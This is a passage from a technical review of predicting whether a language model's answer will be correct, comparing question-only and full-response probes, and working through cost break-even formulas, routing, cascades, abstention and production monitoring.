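These models are old, and the researchers limited solutions to 512 tokens. Evidence from other models is consistent with a modest gap, although most of it comes from predictions made a little way into the response. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) compares probes that use the first 20% of a response with probes that use all of it, for models of three sizes. AUROC stayed at 0.88 for the smallest model, rose from 0.77 to 0.85 for the middle one, and rose from 0.88 to 0.90 for the largest. The study had only 86 questions, so the smaller differences mean little. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses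 measures of uncertainty over the reasoning, and its AUROC rose steadily for all five models as they included more of the text. On GSM8K, the first 300 tokens were enough for an AUROC of up to 0.801.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, reports that a linear probe on Qwen3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH problems after four tokens of reasoning, and did no better later. Much of this comes from telling easy problems from hard ones. Half of the 1,500 problems came from the two easiest levels, where the model solved 85.1%, and half from the two hardest, where it solved 32.1%. A score based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Between four and 32 tokens, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.77 to 0.84 within the easy half and from 0.72 to 0.76 within the hard half. So the probe detected more than the difficulty level,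 and its predictions within each half improved over the first few dozen tokens.

David's figures for later tokens are harder to interpret. Easy problems have short solutions, so a probe at the 300th token covers a harder set of problems than one at the fourth. David also stopped generation at 512 tokens, a limit that 566 of the solutions reached. If most of these truncated solutions were counted as wrong, the probe may have partly learned to predict length.

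### Hard questions and failing attempts

A predictor can succeed by recognizing that a question is hard or that a particular attempt is going wrong. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separated these abilities by sampling 32 solutions to each question and comparing that question's correct and incorrect solutions. A predictor that uses only the question gives all solutions to that question the same score, so its AUROC in this test is 0.5. The table shows averages over four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

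| Probe | Pairs compared | GSM8K | MATH | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the way through | All questions | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 15% of the way through | Same question | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Just before the answer | Same question | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Last step, trained on same-question pairs | Same question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Early in the reasoning, nearly everything the probe detected was about the question. By the end, the hidden states also contained much information about the attempt. The probes had different training data, so the increases are only approximate, but the change from about 0.5 to about 0.8 is much larger than any gap Afzal and colleagues measured. The last row also shows the benefit of training on pairs from the same question, which prevents the probe from relying on the question's difficulty.

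He and colleagues also cut solutions short and had the models complete the phrase "The answer is" 128 times from each point. At early points, almost none of the completions were correct, so the models had not yet worked out the answer, but a probe could already predict quite well whether they would eventually succeed. The probe's AUROC then dipped before rising again towards the end, much as it did on AQuA. They attribute the dip to the question's influence fading as the model writes, before evidence about the answer builds up.

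Token-level certainty, which requires no training, shows a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues averaged it over the start or the end of each response. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions by difficulty about as well as longer stretches, but short openings were close to chance at telling correct from incorrect responses to the same question. The final tokens did better, but even the tokens of the final answer reached only 0.633. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also finds that 64-token stretches near the end are generally the most informative on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU.

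An ordinary AUROC can largely hide this late information. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 99% of the pairs of a correct and an incorrect response came from different questions. One certainty score ordered 80.1% of those pairs correctly but only 58.3% of the pairs from the same question, and its overall AUROC was 0.799. A late predictor can therefore have hardly a better AUROC than an early one and still be much better at choosing among several attempts, which matters only if the system makes more than one.

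### Forty-eight tokens into the reasoning

Kirin tested whether the first few lines of reasoning contain evidence about the attempt as well as the question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs its layers several times (here four) for each token. It answered synthetic logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". Kirin applied a probe to the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only responses that had not yet stated an answer. On 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities over the same stretch.

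Difficulty accounts for much of that difference. On a second set of 1,164 questions with longer proofs, Kirin gave the baseline the token probabilities and six facts about each question, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the interval on the increase just included zero.

The most relevant test for the accuracy gap added the hidden state at the last prompt token to the baseline, which raised its score to 0.709. Adding the hidden states from the first 48 tokens raised it to 0.758, an increase of 0.049 (interval 0.008 to 0.089). So on these questions, waiting for a few lines of reasoning seems to improve prediction about as much as waiting for a complete short answer does in many comparisons. However, the baseline included which option was correct, which a deployed system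 wouldn't know, and the test contained only 59 wrong answers.

Given a correct and an incorrect response to the same question, the probe also scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. It seems to have mainly detected responses that would reach an answer too soon. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, it was right 76% of the time when the incorrect response reached its answer first, and 52% otherwise. A word-frequency model that used only the text of the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe, so this signal is visible in the text.

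It is unclear how far this result extends. On GSM8K, the probe ordered 53% of same-question pairs correctly, and 57% on an earlier version of the model, but neither result was distinguishable from chance. Using nearly all of the reasoning didn't help much. On the first set of questions, a probe given everything up to the final-answer line reached 0.782, compared with 0.758 after 48 tokens. The two figures cover somewhat different responses, and Kirin's probes average the hidden states of all the tokens, which dilutes any evidence at the end.

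### What late predictors miss

Errors are not easy to detect even from a complete solution. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of their two Qwen3 models over the complete reasoning, which ran to thousands of tokens, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.81 for both. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, only 0.03 and 0.04 below the probe.

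The probe also missed most of the wrong solutions when the researchers counted any score of 0.5 or higher as a prediction of success. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it missed 81% of the wrong solutions that a single step had ruined and 47% of those that remained recoverable throughout. It missed wrong solutions to the hopeless problems about as often as those ruined by one step, although one might have expected errors on the hopeless problems to be the easiest to catch because they depend least on the run.

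A probe can miss this many errors and still have an AUROC of 0.81 and good calibration. Most of the solutions were correct, so a calibrated probe gives most of them a score above 0.5, including many wrong ones. A higher cutoff would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. The probe's input also ended before the final answer, and for about half of the solutions it left out the last step of the reasoning. A probe on the exact answer tokens might do better.

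Asking the model to check its own reasoning is an unreliable alternative. In *ReasonOps* (2026), models reread their complete solutions and judged whether they were correct. These judgments separated correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem with an AUROC of 0.512, because the models judged both kinds to be correct at similar rates. Solution length did slightly better, at 0.551. A trained classifier that used only the sequence of reasoning moves, such as backtracking, reached 0.70.

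## Deciding whether to wait for the answer

Whether to wait depends on the costs of generating an answer, delivering a wrong one, and withholding a right one. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest expressing costs like these, and the user's time, in dollars.

### The break-even point

In the earlier example, a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and the system accepts false alarms on 70 of the 700 correct ones. The question-only correctness model catches 104 errors, and the version that reads the full response catches 177. Suppose the system withholds every answer it flags. Let g be the cost of generating an answer, e the harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer, and w the value lost by withholding a right one. The total costs are

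early: 826g + 196e + 70w

late: 1,000g + 123e + 70w

The early system flags 174 questions, 104 that the model would get wrong and 70 that it would get right, and the model never generates answers to them. The late system needs an answer to every question but delivers 73 fewer errors. Both systems withhold 70 right answers, so w cancels out. Waiting is better when 73e is greater than 174g, which means that delivering one error is worse than generating about 2.4 answers.

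For an error rate r, a false-alarm rate f, and early and late predictors that catch shares c₁ and c₂ of the errors, the condition is

e/g > [r·c₁ + (1 − r)·f] / [r·(c₂ − c₁)]

The table keeps the same predictors and false-alarm rate and changes only how often the model is wrong.

| Error rate | Waiting pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 generations |
| 30% | 2.4 generations |
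| 10% | 5.1 generations |
| 5% | 9.2 generations |
| 1% | 42 generations |

The figure rises because a more accurate model makes fewer errors for the late predictor to catch. But at an error rate of 1%, a 10% false-alarm rate makes little sense for either predictor, because out of every 1,000 answers the system would withhold 99 right ones to catch between three and six wrong ones.

The break-even point also depends on the size of the accuracy gap. At a 30% error rate, it is 7.2 generations with the smaller average gap that Bhatnagar and colleagues measured, but 1.1 with the large gap for Llama on math.

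Longer answers cost more to generate, so an error has to cost more before waiting saves money. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses an illustrative price of $30 per million output tokens for a top model. At that price, a 200-token answer costs 0.6 cents, and waiting saves money if an error costs more than 1.4 cents. With 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer costs 60 cents and the break-even point rises to $1.43. Early scores also tend to be weaker for long reasoning, which would favor waiting if late scores weaken less.

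Most errors that people worry about cost more than this. Zellinger and Thomson estimate that an error in medical diagnosis costs $333, based on the average malpractice payout and the chance that an error leads to a claim. Their estimate leaves out the harm to the patient.

The user's time can cost more than the computation. At $1 a minute, the price Zellinger and Thomson suggest for medical note-taking, a five-second wait costs about 8 cents. Adding this to the price of a 200-token answer raises the break-even point from 1.4 cents to about 21 cents. The break-even point is even higher for a chat program that would otherwise display answers as the model writes them, because checking each answer before showing it also makes users wait longer for the answers that pass.

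These figures leave out the compute that the predictors use. If the late predictor uses k more per question than the early one, that extra applies to all 1,000 questions, and waiting is worthwhile when e is more than 2.4g + 13.7k. The break-even value of e rises to 3.8g if k is a tenth of g, and to 16g if k equals g. The correctness model of Xiao and colleagues is at the low end, taking about an eighth of a second per answer.

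### Withholding answers

A system that may decline to answer usually aims to answer as many questions as possible while keeping errors within a limit. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For Llama3-70B at a risk of 5%, Xiao and colleagues' correctness model trained on eight models gave 30.0 points more coverage than the model's own P(True), and 10.8 points more than a correctness model trained on one model's answers. P(True) was a weak baseline here, with an AUROC of 0.584 against 0.849. All three scores use the answer, so this compares only predictors that wait for it.

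The bell-curve assumptions from the errors-caught example give a rough estimate of what waiting adds. With 300 wrong answers in 1,000 and a risk limit of 10%, the system could answer about 230 questions using the question-only predictor and about 570 using the full-response predictor. At a 5% limit, it could answer about 46 and 350. Under a strict limit, the system can answer only the questions with the highest scores, and even among those, a mediocre predictor includes too many errors. These numbers depend heavily on the shape of the curves' tails, so a real system should measure coverage on labeled answers. But a system with a low tolerance for errors probably gains far more from waiting than the difference in AUROC suggests.

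### Choosing a model in advance

A system can send a question to a stronger model instead of declining it. If it decides before generating, only one model has to write an answer. Predicting whether the small model will answer correctly can also add almost no computation. *IntroLM* (2026) describes a router that computes its score while the small model reads the prompt. If the router chooses the small model, that model reuses its processing of the prompt to generate the answer.

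Lugoloobi and colleagues tested routing among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. For each option i, a question-only probe estimated the probability pᵢ that a majority vote of five answers would be correct. The router chose the option with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where cᵢ is the option's average cost, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a larger λ favors cheaper options. The table gives results on the 5,000 MATH test problems.

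| Option | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect knowledge of which options succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The router matched high effort at 69% lower cost, which is the basis for the paper's claim of savings of up to 70%. But most of that saving is available without a router, since medium effort alone costs slightly less and is only 0.7 points less accurate. In a simpler test with two models, the router matched medium effort's accuracy at 17% lower cost, which better indicates what the probes contribute. The last row of the table shows how much a better predictor could still gain.

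On the other two test sets, routing had little or no clear benefit. On GSM8K, the router reached 94.5% for $0.47, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone reached the same accuracy for $0.43. On AIME 2025, the router matched high effort's 93.3% for $1.13 instead of $1.74, but the set has only 30 problems, and the probe for high effort ranked them worse than chance. At a lower budget, the router cost more than medium effort alone ($0.54 against $0.49) for the same 83.3%. The researchers report results for many values of λ on the test problems, and a system that has to fix λ beforehand may do worse than the best of these results.

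Blind mixing, a useful baseline for any router, splits questions between the models at random while matching the router's total cost. Elbakoury and colleagues trained a router on question text and tested it on 2,500 new questions. It got 96.28% right, and blind mixing got 96.32%. In a separate test with three small Qwen models, no learned router met the quality requirement on the calibration data, so the system used the best single model for every question.

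Part of the difficulty is that an error predictor estimates how likely a model is to be wrong, whereas good routing depends on how much the stronger model would improve the answer. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a stronger model raises the success rate from 0.79 to 0.80 on one type of question and from 0.81 to 1.00 on another. A rule that upgrades every question scoring below 0.80 upgrades only the first type, gaining 0.01 and missing a gain of 0.19 on the second. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) similarly notes that a small model's low confidence doesn't mean that a larger model can correct the error.

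### Trying a cheap model first

A cascade has the small model answer first, checks the answer, and escalates to a larger model if the check fails. Each escalated question costs two generations. If the small model costs c_S per question, the check k and the large model c_L, and the check accepts a share a of the answers, the cascade is cheaper than always using the large model when

c_S + k + (1 − a)c_L < c_L, or a > (c_S + k)/c_L

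With a tenfold difference in price and a cheap check, accepting a little over a tenth of the answers is enough to save money.

Waiting for the answer is harder to justify when the alternative is a router that uses only the question to decide whether to send it to a large model. In the 1,000-question example, the late predictor uses 174 more small generations than the early one and sends 73 more questions to the large model. If the large model costs ten times as much and corrects half of the errors it receives, each additional correction requires the equivalent of about 25 small generations. When the system only withheld answers, waiting was worthwhile at 2.4 small generations per additional error caught.

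Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade on 1,319 GSM8K problems. GPT-6 Luna answered each problem, a second call to Luna rated the answer from 0 to 100, and the rating determined whether the problem went to the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol. The cascade got 97.95% of the problems right, against 97.88% for Sol alone, and Sol alone cost 2.19 times as much. Without the cost of the rating calls, that ratio would have been 2.70. Sol got only 94.1% of the problems passed to it right, because many problems that are hard for Luna are also hard for Sol. The cascade did better than the study's learned router, although the two were tested on different questions.

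A formula from Zellinger and Thomson shows what determines a cascade's error rate. Let D be 1 when the system uses the large model and 0 otherwise, let d be the share of questions for which it does, and let E_S and E_L be 1 when the small or large model is wrong. Then

error rate = (1 − d)·P(E_S = 1) + d·P(E_L = 1) + Cov(D, E_L) − Cov(D, E_S)

The first two terms are the error rate of blind mixing. The third is the penalty for escalating questions that the large model also gets wrong, and the last is the benefit of escalating the small model's errors. The formula also applies to routing in advance. In the 1,000-question example, Cov(D, E_S) is 0.104 − 0.174 × 0.3 ≈ 0.052 for the early predictor and 0.177 − 0.247 × 0.3 ≈ 0.103 for the late one. Waiting therefore roughly doubles the benefit, though part of the increase comes from escalating more questions.

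On the hardest MATH problems, Zellinger and Thomson found that Qwen3-235B alone generally beat cascades once an error cost more than $0.10, assuming waiting time cost nothing. A cascade inevitably delivers some of the first model's errors, and above that price they cost more than the cascade saves. The exception was the cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B, which beat Qwen alone for error prices up to $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B but better at checking its own answers. It also graded all the answers using the reference solutions, which may have helped it slightly. Each comparison used only 250 test problems.

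A cascade depends on its check, and some checks are very poor. In Elbakoury and colleagues' test with small Qwen models, 81% of the answers accepted by a confidence-based check were wrong. A fixed rule that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27% of answers, but all of those were right. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that right and wrong answers had the same near-zero average token entropy, so no threshold on that score could separate them. Waiting is more useful for code, because tests can check the answer. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) uses a test run to decide whether to escalate, although a program can pass the available tests and still be wrong.

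### Routing and escalation compared

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) compares the two approaches directly and combines them. The combined method can start with any model. After each answer, it updates its quality estimates and considers every set of models that includes those already run. It picks the set that maximizes expected quality minus λ times cost, then runs the cheapest model in that set that hasn't answered yet. If every model in the set has answered, it stops.

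The table gives average quality, in percent, over a range of budgets. Blind mixing here combines the best single models. The simple cascade passes the question to the next model whenever a score falls below a fixed threshold, and the improved one also uses an estimate of how well the later models will do.

| Test | Blind mixing | Routing | Simple cascade | Improved cascade | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
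| SWE-Bench, ten models | 40.5 | 40.5 | 38.5 | 53.2 | 54.2 |
| Math and code, Qwen models | 45.2 | 58.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| Multiple choice, Llama models | 74.3 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma models | 61.7 | 64.4 | 54.3 | 62.8 | 64.8 |
| Written reasoning, Gemma models | 54.1 | 58.4 | 56.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 |

On SWE-Bench, which consists of real software problems, waiting won easily because the late check ran the benchmark's own tests and so was always right. A working system wouldn't have those tests. On math and code, routing won just as easily because the pool contained specialized models for each subject and the early predictor was told which benchmark each question came from. The last three rows use ordinary estimates based on token probabilities, and are probably closer to what most systems would achieve. The combined method was best or tied for best in every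 row, but on those three it beat the next best method by at most 1.3 points.

Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, found that waiting for the answer helped more when the questions were unlike the router's training data. Across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a question-only router trained on MMLU-Pro had an average AUROC of 0.662 on MMLU-Pro and 0.546 on TriviaQA. Using the average log-probability of the finished answer instead gave 0.681 on MMLU-Pro and 0.782 on TriviaQA.

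Even so, the log-probability gave only a modest benefit when Nguyen used it to escalate MMLU-Pro questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy was 35.8% with the small models alone and 78.7% with Claude alone. Escalating the lowest-scoring 20% of questions gave 45.3%, while escalating a random 20% would give about 44.4%. Escalating the lowest-scoring 80% gave 74.1%, while a random 80% would give about 70.1%. Nguyen describes the 74.1% as preserving 94% of Claude's quality, but random escalation would preserve 89%.

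### A two-stage design

A system can filter out questions the model seems very likely to get wrong, then check its answers to the rest. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that working systems often combine decisions made before and after generation. The threshold for the check on answers should be set before the filter's, because the value of generating an answer depends on whether that check will accept it.

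Once the answer exists, the resources used to generate it are already spent and shouldn't affect whether the system delivers it. If v is the calibrated probability that the answer is correct, delivering it has an expected benefit of vw − (1 − v)e, so the system should deliver it when v is above e/(e + w). If a right answer is worth w = 5 units and a wrong one does e = 10 units of harm, the late threshold is 10/15 ≈ 0.67.

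A developer can set the early threshold by running the small model and the late check on labeled validation questions, then grouping the questions by early score. The filter should stop a group if the answers that pass the check are worth less than the cost of generating and checking answers for the whole group. In an invented example, each group has 100 questions, and generating and checking each answer costs 1 unit.

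| Early score | Right answers delivered | Wrong answers delivered | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 12 | 2 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 20 | 3 | 70 | 100 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 29 | 4 | 105 | 100 |

The early threshold should be about 0.3. Without a late check, the same costs would justify declining every question that scores below about 0.73. The late check makes it safe to attempt many more questions.

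If the system sends rejected questions to a larger model instead of declining them, the cascade rule sets the early threshold. The small model is worth trying when the chance that its answer passes the check is above (c_S + k)/c_L. If the large model is ten times the price of the small one, the filter should skip the small model only when that chance is below roughly one in ten. This assumes that accepted answers are about as good as the large model's.

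Nguyen suggests using the model's advance estimate of its own success, which takes 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, as a filter before the log-probability, which takes 1.5 to 4.8 seconds, but doesn't test the two stages together. After both thresholds are chosen, the later score should be recalibrated on questions that pass the filter, since they are easier than the full set, and the complete system should be tested on new questions. The two scores shouldn't just be averaged, because Nguyen found that averaging them lowered the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.634 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

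*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) reports the closest test. The first model in a cascade returned its answer at high confidence, passed the question to the next model at low confidence, and declined to answer at very low confidence. Compared with cascades where only the last model could decline, this cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average over six benchmarks, while the system declined 4.1% more often. The gain comes from small and large models making some of the same errors. But a combined measure of errors, cost and declined questions improved by only 2.2%, and got worse on some benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, the first model's confidence came from its probabilities for the answer letters, which are available before it writes anything. On the other tasks, it came from a self-check of the finished answer.

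### What to monitor

An early filter leaves no record of its false alarms, because the small model never answers the questions the filter rejects. The system should let a random 1% or 2% of rejected questions through to the small model and grade the results. It should also grade a random sample of delivered answers. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 460 graded answers.

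Elbakoury and colleagues recommend tracking the share of questions that go to each model as well as the quality of the answers. If a router sends too many questions to the expensive model, quality stays high and the only sign of the problem is a rising bill. They also recommend separate error limits for important groups of questions, because failures in one group may not show in the average. In their example, a cheap model is right 99% of the time overall but always wrong about one kind of drug interaction.

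When the questions change, the predictor's scores may only need recalibrating, provided they still rank new labeled questions well. When the model changes, a hidden-state probe needs retraining because the same prompt produces different hidden states. Providers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so it helps to rerun a fixed set of labeled questions regularly and look for shifts in accuracy or scores. When prices change, the predictors remain valid, but the early threshold and the choice of model need recalculating.
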